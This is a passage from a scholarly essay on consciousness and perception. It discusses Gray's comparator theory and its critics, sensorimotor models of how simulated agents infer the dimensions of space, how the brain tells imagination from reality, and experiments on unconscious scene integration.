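Gray argued that unconscious processes do two other jobs that people often assign to consciousness. One is binding, in which the brain combines features it processes in different places, such as a banana's colour and shape, into a single object. The other is intentionality, the way a mental state can be about something, such as a banana or a danger. For example, the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit enters awareness already looking like one animal or the other, rather than as neutral lines that people then interpret.

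If the same is true of hearing, the scrape already sounded like something outside the window when the woman first experienced it. So Gray's theory doesn't support the claim that people need experience to place a sound in a scene. His argument can apply only to corrections, such as deciding a few moments later that the sound came from the attic.

He also conceded that the theory doesn't explain why the display feels like anything. In *Consciousness*, Gray calls his project "creeping up on the hard problem", and he didn't get as far as solving it. *Correlating mind and body*, a commentary printed with his 1995 article, objects that he never gets beyond a "brute" correlation between the comparator and consciousness, and adds that levels of description need not correlate at all. Gray agreed that he was proposing only a correlation. In a passage that Velmans quotes, he wrote that scientists can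 give "a perfectly good materialist account of brain events" without mentioning consciousness, which he included mainly because people have it.

### Whether an unconscious comparator would do as well

Bacrac objects that detecting errors and smoothing visual signals would be just as useful to an animal whose brain did both unconsciously. A robot that touched a hot pan could store the temperature and the position of its hand, work out which part of its plan had failed, and keep its hand further away next time. It might do all this without feeling any pain.

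Velmans had already argued more generally that if we describe a function as information processing, we can explain how a brain performs it without referring to consciousness. Combining signals, comparing them with a prediction and revising a plan are all information processing, so the argument also applies to late error detection.

This shows that nothing in the definition of late error detection requires experience. But it leaves open whether human brains can do this without experience, which only evidence about people could settle.

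The evidence suggests that the comparison itself does not require experience. *Consciousness beyond the comparator* (1995) argues that people can decide whether two things match without any resulting experience, and the hippocampus responds to rare tones even in anaesthetised patients. Gray could accept this evidence, because he already regarded the comparison as unconscious. To refute him, researchers would have to show that people can take the second look without experience. That is much harder, because a person who combines information from several senses and uses it to revise her plans has access to that information, and access nearly always comes with experience.

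In 2017, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider distinguished two computations that people call "consciousness". One makes selected information available throughout the brain, and the other monitors the brain's own processing and produces a sense of certainty or error. On their view, the woman's sense that she has miscounted the stairs is a form of consciousness, and a machine could in principle have it too. Someone who separates experience from access will reply that this explains how the brain registers the mistake, but not why registering it feels like anything.

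Gray expected the objection. He accepted that as soon as researchers identify, or even postulate, the brain processes that accompany a conscious function, those processes seem sufficient to perform it. One of his replies was that if consciousness evolved, it "must confer survival value and therefore must affect behaviour". This doesn't follow, because evolution also produces side effects. The sound of a heartbeat, for instance, doesn't help the heart pump blood. Ellard (1995), in *Context and consciousness*, likewise argues that we cannot be sure human consciousness has survival value.

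Gray also replied by proposing more functions for consciousness. Language and science depend on people agreeing about what they perceive, and he thought this agreement must rest on conscious perceptions. He also thought that appreciating a sonata is simply appreciating how it sounds. Bacrac answers that if the brain produces the experience of the sonata, it could produce the appreciation too. Agreement doesn't obviously need experience either, since two cameras can both register a light as red.

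These functions would also not help an animal without language, science or music, although Gray believed that some such animals are conscious. Ellard suggests looking for the precursors of human consciousness in such animals. His example is the Mongolian gerbil, whose decision to flee from a probable predator depends on context. The gerbil evidently relates what it sees to its surroundings, but nobody knows whether it needs phenomenal experience to do so.

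Dempsey thinks that Gray considered a better reply and was wrong to reject it. On this reply, an experience is identical to certain brain activity, so it causes whatever that activity causes. Pain could then teach people to avoid hot pans, just as brain activity does. Gray admitted that this view would avoid both dualism and the conclusion that experience has no effects. But he rejected it as a "pious hope" because nobody had explained why this particular activity should be identical to an experience.

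Dempsey replies that this is the wrong kind of explanation to demand. Even if he is right, the identity would not show that late error detection always requires experience, because a robot with different parts might do the same job without feeling anything.

### Whether a display needs a viewer

Critics ask who or what would look at a display of the world inside the brain. If the viewer were a little person inside the head, she would need experiences of her own, and we would then have to explain those with another display and another viewer. Closer to Truth notes that two reviewers of Gray's book, Uriah Kriegel and Stephen Biggs, raised this problem.

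Gray answered that unconscious systems create the display and other unconscious systems use it. He compared conscious perception to a sketch of a scene. Someone may consult a sketch later and act differently because of it, but the sketch doesn't start or stop any action.

This removes the little person, but it strengthens the earlier objection. If unconscious systems use the display, they presumably respond to the information in it. The system that corrects the woman's count of the stairs needs the information that the floor came early, and it would make the same correction whether or not the display felt like anything. Gray could avoid this objection by saying that the feeling itself affects those systems, but his theory has no mechanism for that.

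Blackmore has a related complaint about Gray's claim that the comparator works unconsciously and its results then "enter consciousness". She asks whether consciousness is supposed to be a place in the brain and, if it isn't, what turns the brain activity into an experience. She finds no answer in the theory.

### What the comparator contributes

In 1995 Gray made the stronger claim that the comparator's outputs correspond to the contents of consciousness. He thought that at this level of the brain's organisation, the meaning of information has effects beyond those of the signals that carry it.

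Dennett (1995), in *Overworking the Hippocampus*, argues that no comparator could work like that. It can respond only to the physical pattern of the activity reaching it, which either sets off the alarm or doesn't. Evolution may have tuned the comparator so that the alarm usually goes off when something important has changed, which would make it look to an observer as if the comparator responds to meaning. Similarly, DNA specifies proteins through chemical reactions that involve no understanding. For the subiculum to respond to meaning directly, it would have to understand everything it received, which would take most of the abilities of a whole mind.

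Dennett says that any sensible theory of consciousness must be built from "merely syntactic" operations like the comparator's, which depend only on the form of signals. But he objects to locating consciousness in any one of these parts. In his view, whether a message becomes conscious depends on what the rest of the brain then does with it, not on when it arrives at some special place. He and Gray therefore agree that the comparator could detect a mismatch with no experience of its own.

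Velmans raised a different objection to Gray's claim about meaning. Gray linked the conscious level of the brain to "cognitively penetrable" information, which a person's knowledge or beliefs can alter. Velmans pointed out that a bee sting is felt consciously, but knowing all about bees does not change how it feels.

The effects of brain damage also count against locating experience in the subiculum. Benjamin Libet pointed out to Gray that if activity there were necessary for experience, destroying the area should dull or abolish experience. Gray called this prediction "apparently false". People who lose the hippocampus on both sides have severe trouble forming new memories, but they still see, hear and feel pain.

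In *Septohippocampal comparator* (1995), Marcel Kinsbourne proposed a more modest role for the comparator, as part of a feedback loop that strengthens the brain's representations of new things and so makes people more likely to experience or remember them. This fits the evidence from brain damage better, because a person without the loop would still have experiences, though new things might stand out less. It also fits what happened on the stairs, where the woman's vivid experience of the jolt follows the mismatch. On this account, detecting novelty helps to shape experience without any help from it.

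Other commentators also gave the comparator a smaller role. *Reticular-thalamic activation of the cortex generates conscious contents* (1995) accepts that it contributes to awareness but denies that it explains how the brain generates the contents of awareness. Duch, in *Transparent theory of consciousness*, says it affects those contents because it is "just a selective attention mechanism". If Duch is right, Gray's theory faces the same difficulty as the claim that people need conscious analysis to identify unfamiliar things, because attention may perform the function attributed to consciousness.

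J. D. Smith, in *The homunculus at home* (1995), noted that Gray's theory makes matches as prominent in consciousness as mismatches. An animal approaching food, for example, would be conscious of each sign that things were going as expected. Rival theories in cognitive psychology, by contrast, link consciousness especially to novelty and difficulty. Everyday experience seems to support Gray, because people experience the notes they expect in a favourite song as vividly as any others. But if so, most experience has little to do with errors, and it is odd to describe experience as an error detector.

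A defender of Gray could reply that the model must include what went as expected, because the brain needs that background to find what went wrong. The woman cannot tell that she miscounted the stairs unless she has information about the stairs she counted correctly. This is reasonable, and by 2004 Gray was saying that the unexpected has "an especially privileged chance" of becoming conscious, which is closer to the rival theories. But the reply only explains why the model has to be detailed, and a detailed model could still be unconscious.

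### Synaesthesia and the separation of experience from function

Gray also argued that experience can be separated from function, citing people whose synaesthesia makes them see colours when they hear words. He was arguing against functionalism, which identifies an experience with what it does. He reasoned that if functionalism is true, any difference in experience must come with a difference in function, and vice versa.

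He thought that coloured hearing breaks both rules. A synaesthete can experience the same red when she looks at a tomato and when she hears a certain word, although seeing and hearing work quite differently. Hearing the word is also a single function that produces two kinds of experience, a sound and a colour. Using brain imaging, Gray's group found that spoken words activated V4, a colour area of the visual cortex, without involving the earlier stages of vision. Some synaesthetes even see a different colour from the one they hear named, which seems to serve no purpose.

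A functionalist can rightly reply that the synaesthete's brain processes the word differently from other people's, as the activity in V4 shows. She can also say which colour she saw and use it to remember the word, which other people cannot do. So her extra experience comes with extra function, and Gray's examples refute only a crude functionalism that ignores these differences.

The argument also fits badly with the rest of Gray's theory. According to Blackmore, he thought evolution might have paired functions with different experiences from ours, or with none. If so, a brain could detect its errors without experience, as his critics said. Gray needed experience to be separate enough from function to refute functionalism, but tied closely enough to error detection that evolution would have kept it for that purpose. Both could be true if experience is one of several ways to detect errors,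 but then error detection doesn't require it.

### Other accounts of an inner world

Like Gray, the Finnish researcher Antti Revonsuo thinks that people experience a model built by the brain. He calls consciousness a simulation of the world and takes dreams as his main evidence, since a dreamer experiences people and places with almost no input from the senses. He has proposed that dreaming evolved because it let our ancestors rehearse their responses to threats. Rehearsal is useful, but it isn't clear that it has to be conscious. A chess program can improve by playing thousands of games against itself, and few people think it experiences them.

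Steven Lehar argues that the inner model must exist because experience comes at the end of a chain of signals that starts in the outside world and ends with activity in the brain. He concludes that we cannot be experiencing the world at the beginning of the chain, so we must be experiencing a copy in our heads. Many philosophers would reply that the chain is how we perceive the outside world, and that what we perceive need not be a copy. Even if Lehar is right about where the experienced world is, his argument doesn't show that a copy nobody experienced would be any less useful.

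The British philosopher David Pearce comes closest to answering this objection. He thinks that a brain can combine its signals into one experienced world only through quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as a single system, and that ordinary computers can never do the same. He points to people who, after brain damage, can see only one object at a time or cannot see motion. If he is right, a machine without experience cannot have a unified model like ours.

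However, those patients have lost the ability to process certain information as well as certain experiences, so their difficulties don't show which loss causes them. A driverless car also combines signals from cameras and radar into one model of the road and uses it to correct its steering, without the kind of quantum coherence Pearce has in mind. Physicists generally expect coherence between neurons in a warm brain to last less than a trillionth of a second, whereas Gray's comparator needs about a tenth of a second to make one comparison.

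## Recovering an external world from correlations among signals

Gray and his critics disagreed about whether a brain's model of the world has to be experienced, but both assumed that a brain can build one. The brain has to build it from signals that all arrive as the same kind of electrical pulse, whether they come from the eyes, ears or muscles, and nothing in a pulse shows whether its cause lies outside the body. A robot whose cables were plugged in at random would face the same problem. It would receive hundreds of changing numbers, send out hundreds more, and have to work out which of them depended on the world and which on its own body.

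Brains are probably born with part of the answer wired in. But if a program can find the answer from its inputs and outputs alone, then signals and memory are enough for at least part of attributing a sound to an outside source.

### Changes that movement can cancel

The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought our idea of space comes from "compensable" changes, which are changes in sensory input that an agent can cancel by moving. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) illustrates his idea with a red ball. If the ball moves a metre to the left, the signals from your retina change, but you can restore them by walking a metre to the left. If the ball turns green, walking won't restore them. A brain can find compensable changes without knowing what a ball is. It only has to register that its inputs changed while it was sending no commands, and that a later command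 brought the old inputs back.

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this idea into a procedure for working out the dimension of outside space. The procedure counts the independent ways in which an agent's inputs can change. Let m be the number when only the body moves, e the number when only the environment changes, and b the number when both change. The number of compensable changes, d, is then:

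d = m + e − b

If the body and the environment can each produce a change, m + e counts it twice and b counts it once. The difference, m + e − b, is therefore the number of changes that both can produce, and the body can cancel those.

Suppose a robot eye slides along a track, and a lamp slides along a parallel track and can change in brightness. The eye has several light cells, so moving the lamp affects the eye's signals differently from dimming it. When only the eye moves, the signals can change in one independent way. When only the lamp changes, they can change in two. When both change, they can still change in only two, because sliding the eye left has the same effect as sliding the lamp right. So d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the robot can infer that its world has one dimension.

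A rigid object in ordinary space can move in six independent ways, since it can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. In a space of n dimensions, the number is n(n + 1)/2. An agent that can make all these movements and finds that six of them are independent can therefore infer that space has three dimensions.

To estimate each count, the program makes many tiny random changes and records the effect on the inputs. It then works out how many independent directions of change it needs to describe the records. A few directions account for nearly all the variation before a sharp drop, and the program counts those.

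Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tried a similar method on a simulated rat's head in a companion paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world*. The head had two eyes with 40 light cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. A random mixing of these 90 signals produced the 300 inputs that the program received, and another random mixing turned its 300 outputs into 16 controls for the head and eyes. The scrambling does not hide the structure, because situations that produce the same sensor signals also produce the same scrambled inputs, so a movement that cancels a change will still cancel it.

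The program found 14 independent changes when the head moved, although there were 16 controls, because in each eye the pupil and the eyelids both varied only the amount of light and so counted as one. It found 27 when the nine light sources moved, three for each source, and 35 when everything moved. The result was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for three-dimensional space. The program also found commands that produced these six changes. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands moved its parts without coordination.

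| Simulated agent | Body moves (m) | Environment changes (e) | Both change (b) | Compensable changes (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye and lamp on tracks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rat's head with nine light sources | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |
| Head that turns but cannot travel, with three lights | 9 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

The last row comes from *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018). The simulated head could turn but not travel, and the lights could move only over the surface of a sphere around it, so the correct number of dimensions was 3. A flat world would also give 3, because an object on a table can slide in two directions and turn about one axis. The count alone does not distinguish these worlds, so an agent would also have to check how the movements combine. The order of two slides does not affect where an object ends up,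 but the order of turns about different axes generally does. The companion paper mentions first experiments on measuring this.

The counts are also hard to estimate. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the standard method worked well when no movement was larger than a millionth of a degree, but got steadily worse as movements grew, because the relation between movement and input is curved. A method designed for curved data never gave the right value for m or b, and gave the right value for e only around 40 per cent of the time, apparently because changes in a few directions obscured the rest.

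A re-implementation of the 2003 simulations shows the same fragility. The simplest agent in Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* has two eyes that can each move in six ways, and its world contains three lights that can each move in three ways. The counts should therefore be 12 for the eyes, 9 for the lights and 15 for both together, so the first two should add up to 6 more than the third. In the sample output, the counts are 10, 5 and 11, and the difference is 4. The counting rule is sound, but an agent that relied on these estimates would be wrong about its world.

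Another agent in the code can open and close its pupils, in a world where the lights vary in brightness. It can compensate for a dimming light by widening its pupils, so according to the documentation there should be one extra compensable change. The rule therefore counts any change the agent can compensate for, whether or not a physicist would call it spatial.

### Learning what a displacement is

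Terekhov and O'Regan show how an agent could learn to tell that something has moved, and how far, which it cannot work out from a count of dimensions. In their simplest example, the agent has one light sensor, which a muscle slides back and forth inside its body. The agent scans its surroundings and records the light at each muscle reading. If the surroundings then shift, the light no longer matches the record.

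The agent scans again and looks for matches. If the light it used to find at muscle reading 3 now appears at reading 5, the agent stores the pair (3, 5). A full set of pairs is a function, φ, that links each old reading to a new one. For any given shift, φ is the same wherever the shift starts and whatever the surroundings contain, so it represents the shift separately from the thing that shifted. With one sensor, many matches would be accidental, but an agent with many sensors can require all of them to match at once.

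Terekhov and O'Regan simulated an agent with nine light sensors on a sliding retina, in a world of 200 lights. It learned 8,281 functions, one for each displacement it tried. When a circle and then a star moved by the same amount, the same function accounted for both. In pilot runs, some changes stretched the surroundings as well as shifting them. The functions learned from these changes contained less than 3 per cent as many pairs as those for a pure shift, so the agent could have discarded them by setting a minimum number of pairs. The agent could also tell a change caused by its own jump from a change in the shape of what it was looking at.

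An earlier paper by Terekhov and O'Regan, *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, argues that notions such as space are laws about how sensory input can change, not only statistical patterns in it. This qualifies the claim that correlations are enough, because the correlations here include the agent's own actions. An agent that only watched could record which inputs tend to occur together, but it could not discover which changes it can cancel by acting.

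The actions available to an agent also limit what it treats as spatial. The simulated retina could slide but not turn, so the agent classified an object's position as spatial but not its orientation. Terekhov and O'Regan compare this with a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which one kitten walked about and pulled another in a basket. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the active kitten learned to guide its movements normally by sight. The experiment shows that action matters for visual guidance, though the passive kitten may still have had some idea of space.

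The most revealing of these agents cannot move around. It has a single hair cell, like those in the ear, and can tune the cell by changing its stiffness. Its world consists of continuous notes and chords. When a chord moves up by a certain interval, the agent finds that it can restore the old input by retuning its cell, and it learns a function for each interval. It develops something like displacement and relative position, based on differences in pitch. Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that our own idea of space could also be a construct, and that physical space need not exist.

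The agent would be wrong to think that a chord had travelled across a room, but right that something other than its own retuning had changed its input. So the method can separate outside changes from the agent's own and still misdescribe the outside. This leaves open whether any structure inside such an agent is *about* the world or merely matches it.

### Places from sequences

A robot arm with spare joints can put its camera in the same place in many ways, such as with its elbow up or down. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a simulation of such an arm with a retina at its end. If two arm postures give the same inputs in every environment, the agent can treat them as one. In the simulation, the groups of postures formed a plane combined with a circle, which matches the positions and directions the retina could take.

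Often, however, one sensation occurs in several places. Suppose a cleaning robot can feel only the floor beneath it and travels round a loop of mat, tiles, rug and tiles again. If its memory has a single entry for "tiles", the robot cannot predict what follows them, because the mat and the rug are equally likely. Each prediction from tiles carries 1 bit of surprise, which averages half a bit per step over the loop.

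A clone-structured graph solves the problem by giving each sensation several entries, called clones. The program learns the probability of moving from each clone to every other. It starts with slightly unequal random probabilities, estimates which clones best explain the sequence so far, adjusts the probabilities to fit, and repeats. In the robot's case, one clone of "tiles" ends up following the mat and leading to the rug, while another follows the rug and leads to the mat. Surprise falls to zero, and the robot can tell from what came before which of the two tiled places it is in.

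The robot could get the same result by remembering its last two sensations. But if each stretch of tiles took five steps to cross, it would have to remember six, and a table of long sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Clones avoid this because the current clone can store the relevant information about the past. Two routes to the same place can also end at the same clone, so the robot can use what it learned there on one route when it arrives by the other.

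Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Space is a latent sequence*, argue that the hippocampus works in a similar way. On their view, an animal learns to predict sequences of sensations and so acquires something that works like a map, without having to start with one. They use their model to explain, among other things, "splitter cells", which respond differently at one spot in a maze depending on the animal's route. The model reproduces a range of recordings, though other models might reproduce them by different means.

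Clones can represent contexts as well as places. The same click may come from the fridge when it follows a hum and from the garden gate when it follows footsteps. If the woman's brain has learned both sequences, it can distinguish the two clicks even though they sound the same. This relates the click to earlier input and to an event, but it does not yet locate anything in an external world, because a clone-structured graph would assign clones to the notes of an imagined tune in the same way.

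Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, proposes that a predictive system should create a new entry in memory when several large prediction errors occur together and last long enough. For example, if an unpredicted scrape, whistle and flicker of light at the window occurred together, the system would provisionally attribute them to one hidden cause. If the cause never recurred, the entry would fade.

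Aksyuk claims that the contents of these new entries are the contents of access consciousness. This proposal is conceptual, and no simulation supports it. If it is right, a machine that learned new external causes in this way would have access consciousness. Aksyuk treats phenomenal experience as the system's model of its own functioning.

### Subtracting one's own movements

When the woman turns her head, the sound at each ear changes although nothing outside has moved. Her brain can allow for this by using a copy of the command that it sent to her neck. From the copy it predicts how the input should change, and then it subtracts the prediction from the actual change. What remains is evidence of an outside cause:

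outside change = actual change − predicted effect of own movement

Suppose the scrape comes from straight ahead and she turns her head 30 degrees to the left. If the source has stayed still, the sound should now come from 30 degrees to her right. If it comes from 50 degrees to her right instead, the source has probably moved, which would account for the extra 20 degrees.

The effect of a missing prediction is easy to observe. The world seems to stay still when people move their eyes normally, but it seems to jump when they push gently on one eyeball with a finger. The image moves across the retina in both cases, but when the finger moves the eye, the brain has sent no command to the eye muscles from which to predict the movement. People also find it hard to tickle themselves, but a touch they deliver through a robot feels more ticklish if the robot delays it by a fifth of a second, presumably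 because the touch no longer arrives when the brain predicted it.

Subtraction can also help the woman tell whether the strange ringing is in the street or in her own ears. Turning her head should change the balance between her ears if the ringing is in the street, but make no difference if it is in her ears. Someone can similarly identify an afterimage (the spot left by a bright light) because it moves with the eyes. In each of these cases, a system can use the relation between its commands and its inputs to decide whether a signal has an outside source.

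A wrong prediction about the body can also leave a remainder. If the woman's neck is stiff and her head turns only 20 degrees instead of the predicted 30, a stationary sound will leave a remainder of 10 degrees. That remainder alone does not show whether the sound moved or her head turned less than predicted. Stretch signals from the neck muscles can help her brain tell the difference. Comparing several sounds can also help, since a badly predicted turn would displace all of them together.

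Subtraction also requires a command to copy. It is less obvious what the brain could subtract when someone lies still and imagines a scrape.

### Perception and imagery

Imagining a pattern uses many of the same visual areas as seeing one, so a brain needs a way to tell them apart. It might subtract what it intended to imagine, as it subtracts the sensory effects of its own movements. Or it might use signal strength, since signals from imagining are usually weaker.

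Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming tested these possibilities in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). Online participants imagined tilted stripes while they watched visual noise. After several such trials, and without warning, faint real stripes could appear in the noise, at the same tilt as the imagined stripes or a different one. The experimenters then asked whether anything real had been on the screen. Anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would start looking for them, so the experimenters could use only one such trial per person and had to test hundreds of people.

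People with more vivid imagery were more likely to say that the stripes were real, which would not have happened if their brains had subtracted the imagined stripes. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain adds the imagined and real signals together and judges the result to be real if it crosses a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 10, a faint real pattern with a strength of 7 and an imagined one with a strength of 4 would each fall short, but together they would reach 11.

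For their 2025 brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Fleming and two colleagues asked 26 people to look for a faint pattern, present in noise on half the trials, while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. People were more likely to report a real pattern when they vividly imagined the same one, even if there was none. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, predicted these judgements whether the signal was real or imagined. The anterior insula, further forward, was also involved when people judged something to be real, and may apply the threshold for that judgement.

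These results concern faint patterns that people had been told to imagine, and vivid imagery may also have lowered their criterion for saying "real". Still, the results count against the idea that the brain reliably labels every signal with its origin.

### Whether a label has to be felt

Dessalles and Zalla (1996), in *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argue that experience itself serves as the label for a mental state's origin. They cite memory research in which people seem to judge where a state came from by its sensory detail. A memory rich in colour and sound seems like something that happened, while one without them seems like bare knowledge. Patients who confabulate mix up what they have imagined, perceived and remembered. Dessalles and Zalla infer that a state's phenomenal qualities carry information about its origin, and that evolution selected experience partly for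 this purpose.

Dessalles and Zalla think that the simpler method a computer would use would not work in a brain. A computer would attach a header to each message to identify its type, as email programs do. It can pass on a text with its header intact, but each stage of a brain's processing turns its input into something different. Cells that detect edges take in points of light and send on edges, so the points are no longer represented, and a header attached to them would be lost too.

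The computer scientist Drew McDermott reached the opposite conclusion when he considered how people tell perceptions from mental images. The philosopher David Armstrong had asked what distinguishes the two, and David Hume had suggested that images are less vivid. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, McDermott replies that the problem disappears if the brain is a computer. A tax program may hold the same number for dividends and for income from tax-free bonds, and nobody wonders how it tells them apart. Either no process ever examines both numbers at the same point, or each comes with "a further bit of information" that gives its category.

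He treats the location of pain in the same way. A signal from the toe specifies that the pain is in the toe, so nothing further has to project it there. This also explains why a damaged nerve can cause pain far from the damage. The nerve sends a false signal, and the person feels pain at the location the signal specifies.

McDermott is right that a stored tag could work in principle. Dessalles and Zalla's objection to headers is weaker than it looks, because a tag does not have to travel with the message. A separate set of cells could register that the eyes are currently driving the visual areas, and other systems could read those cells directly. Dessalles and Zalla admit in a note that neurons could technically be made to perform any computation, and claim only that headers are biologically implausible.

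But McDermott's answer makes the distinction sound more reliable than it is in people. Vivid imagery can lead people to report stripes that were not there, which would not happen if each state came with a correct tag. Dijkstra and Fleming's results favour Hume, and they also fit Dessalles and Zalla's claim that people judge by the richness of a state. The results would also fit a tag that the brain works out from signal strength, since that tag would be wrong whenever an image was strong enough.

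These results do not show that the strength has to be felt. A threshold on the activity of a visual area is an operation on signals, and a robot could apply one to its own simulations. Dessalles and Zalla need a further argument to show that experience itself has a function, and they offer one based on vowels. The vowels "a", "i" and "u" are far apart in their acoustic properties, which makes them easy to tell apart, and they also sound very different to us. Dessalles and Zalla say that if experience were a mere by-product of brain processing, we would have no reason to expect this match. They also ask why there are no colours that look identical to us but that we can still distinguish.

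Blindsight patients, whom Dessalles and Zalla mention, come close to being such a case, since they respond differently to different stimuli while reporting that they see nothing. We would also expect experience to match discrimination if experience were identical to the processing that distinguishes the vowels, or a regular effect of it. Similarly, a thermometer's display matches the temperature without helping the thermometer measure it. The argument therefore counts only against the view that experience is an accidental by-product with no systematic link to what the brain registers.

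### What the designers supply

These programs start with fewer labels than most robots, but their designers still give them a lot of help. Philipona and colleagues kept the environment still while the rat's head moved, so that they could count the changes due to the body alone. The program did not have to find out that nothing else was moving. A baby has no such guarantee, although it might manage without one if its surroundings are usually still.

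Terekhov and O'Regan list what their agent needs. Its muscle readings must correspond reliably to its sensor's positions. This would not be true of an agent that walked, because repeating the same leg muscle movements would take it to different places. The same displacements must recur often enough, in different surroundings, for the agent to learn them. The surroundings must also be varied enough for each displacement to change the input. They cite kittens that were raised among vertical stripes and later failed to respond to moving horizontal objects.

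The programmers also decided how close two inputs must be to count as a match, and gave the agent as much memory and computing power as it needed. In a clone-structured graph, programmers decide how many clones each sensation may have. They usually also sort the inputs into distinct sensations before learning begins, so "tiles" is a category from the start, which again raises the problem of choosing the description.

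The designers may have been able to make these choices well only because they experience space themselves, but their programs run without using that experience. Natural selection could also have given brains similar starting assumptions, since animals that treated compensable changes as movements would have been better at catching food.

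## Fitting objects and words into context without awareness

Programs can relate signals to one another without relying on phenomenal experience, but human brains might still need it to do so. Psychologists test this by showing people a picture or a few words that they aren't aware of seeing, then looking for signs that their brains have related the parts to each other. One such picture shows basketball players with a watermelon instead of a ball. Players and watermelons are both familiar, so only the combination is odd. If people respond differently to this picture than to one with a ball, without being aware of seeing either, their brains may have related the object to the scene without awareness.

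### Hidden scenes

Experimenters often use continuous flash suppression to hide a picture for several seconds. They show the picture to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other. At first the participant sees only the pattern, but the picture usually becomes visible after a few seconds, and she presses a key when she sees it. The experimenters compare her times for different kinds of picture. If one kind regularly becomes visible sooner, they infer that her brain was treating the two kinds differently before she could see either.

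Mudrik, Breska and colleagues (2011), in *Integration without awareness*, compared normal scenes with scenes that contained an odd object. The odd scenes reached awareness sooner. The researchers concluded that people don't need awareness to relate an object to its background or to register how likely it is to be there, though they may need it to deal with novel situations. The result was surprising because, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Discover We’ve Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*, most neurologists and cognitive psychologists thought that unconscious processing could take in only one object or word at a time. It would also fit Gray's view that an unconscious process detects a mismatch and that experience follows.

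But breakthrough times are hard to interpret. A watermelon differs from a basketball in colour and texture as well as in being out of place, and a more conspicuous object might break through sooner regardless of its meaning. Pictures also don't break through all at once. Kobylka, Persike and Meinhardt (2017), in *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category*, hid a face or a house on one side of the screen. People could tell which side it was on about half a second before they could tell what it was. Someone who can already see part of a scene might press the key sooner because that part looks odd, and the difference in times would then come from what they saw.

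Moors, Boelens and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Integration Without Awareness*, ran three experiments to test whether the result could be reproduced and whether simple visual differences might explain it. They also turned scenes upside down, which makes them harder to understand but leaves their colours and contrasts unchanged, so it should weaken an effect of meaning but not an effect of contrast. They found no convincing difference between odd and normal scenes, and no sign that turning them upside down mattered.

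A second finding seemed for a while to support unconscious integration. Mudrik and Koch (2013), in *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, briefly showed people a scene, using a mask to keep them from seeing it. The scene might show a man pouring coffee into a mug or into a roll of toilet paper. People then judged whether a second, visible scene was normal or odd, and they were slower if the hidden scene had been odd. But Biderman and Mudrik (2018), in *Evidence for Implicit—But Not Unconscious—Processing of Object-Scene Relations*, could not reproduce this effect either, and their statistical analysis favoured there being no effect. Mudrik had helped produce both original findings, so a critic's bias is unlikely to explain this conclusion.

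There is some evidence on the other side. *Semantic-based crossmodal processing during visual suppression* reports that people became aware of hidden films of familiar events sooner when they heard a matching soundtrack, and that the same was true of still pictures. A soundtrack played before the film made no significant difference, so the sound probably did more than remind people of the event. But the people in this study heard the sound consciously. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, point out that workspace theories can accommodate results like this, because information about the audible sound would reach every system in the brain, including the one processing the hidden picture. So the result doesn't show that a brain can relate two things when the person is aware of neither.

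There is currently no reliable evidence that people register an odd object in a scene they cannot see. The possibility has not been ruled out, since three experiments with one method may have missed a small effect.

### Whether a hidden scene can help identify an object

People also use context to work out what something is. A yellow circle on a table might be a lemon or a tennis ball, but if it's hanging from a tree, it is almost certainly a lemon. In *Awareness is needed for contextual effects in ambiguous object recognition*, Tal, Sar-Shalom and colleagues (2024) tested whether context still has this effect when people are unaware of it. They blurred pictures of objects with similar outlines, such as a fish and a leaf, until people could easily confuse them. They placed each blurred object on a scene that suited one of the two possible objects, such as a coral reef or a tree, and asked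 people which object they had seen.

In the first experiment, the scene appeared for 33 milliseconds and the object for 183 milliseconds. The experimenters made the scene visible by following it with a blank screen for 100 milliseconds and then a mask, and hid it by showing the mask immediately and the blank afterwards. Twelve people did the visible version and 34 did the hidden one. After each trial, people rated how well they had seen the scene, and the experimenters excluded hidden-version trials on which people reported seeing any of it.

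When people saw the scene, they tended to choose the object that suited it, so they often took a blurred fish on a tree for a leaf. The scene had no reliable effect when they didn't see it, but they still chose the object's original identity more often than chance, which means they were using the little detail left after blurring. The test was therefore sensitive enough to detect at least one subtle influence. Two more experiments, in which the object came just after the scene or 130 milliseconds before it, gave the same result. In total, 137 people took part.

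Surroundings that people are unaware of can still affect perception in simpler ways. Tal and colleagues cite experiments in which an unseen background made a patch look brighter or darker, and others in which unseen tilted stripes made the upright stripes they surrounded seem to lean. The visual system could produce both effects by comparing neighbouring points or angles, without identifying any object.

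An experiment by Dan Biderman and colleagues (2020) suggests a limit to such effects. They showed people a shape that could be either a B or a 13. People were slightly more likely to call it 13 if a hidden 12 and 14 appeared beside it, and more likely to call it B if the hidden neighbours were A and C. But hidden letters that would have formed a word with an ambiguous letter had no effect on how people read it. The first result only requires the brain to register that there are numbers nearby, without working out that 13 comes between 12 and 14, whereas using a word requires it to combine the letters in order.

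*Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) describes five experiments on relating one object to another, which should be easier than interpreting a whole scene. In the first, twelve people saw a pair of related objects, such as a camera and a tripod, or an unrelated pair, such as fireworks and chewing gum. A second pair then gradually appeared, and the participants said whether the objects in that pair were related.

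| First pair | People | Response when both pairs were related or both unrelated | Response when only one pair was related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 12 | 1,419 milliseconds | 1,583 milliseconds |
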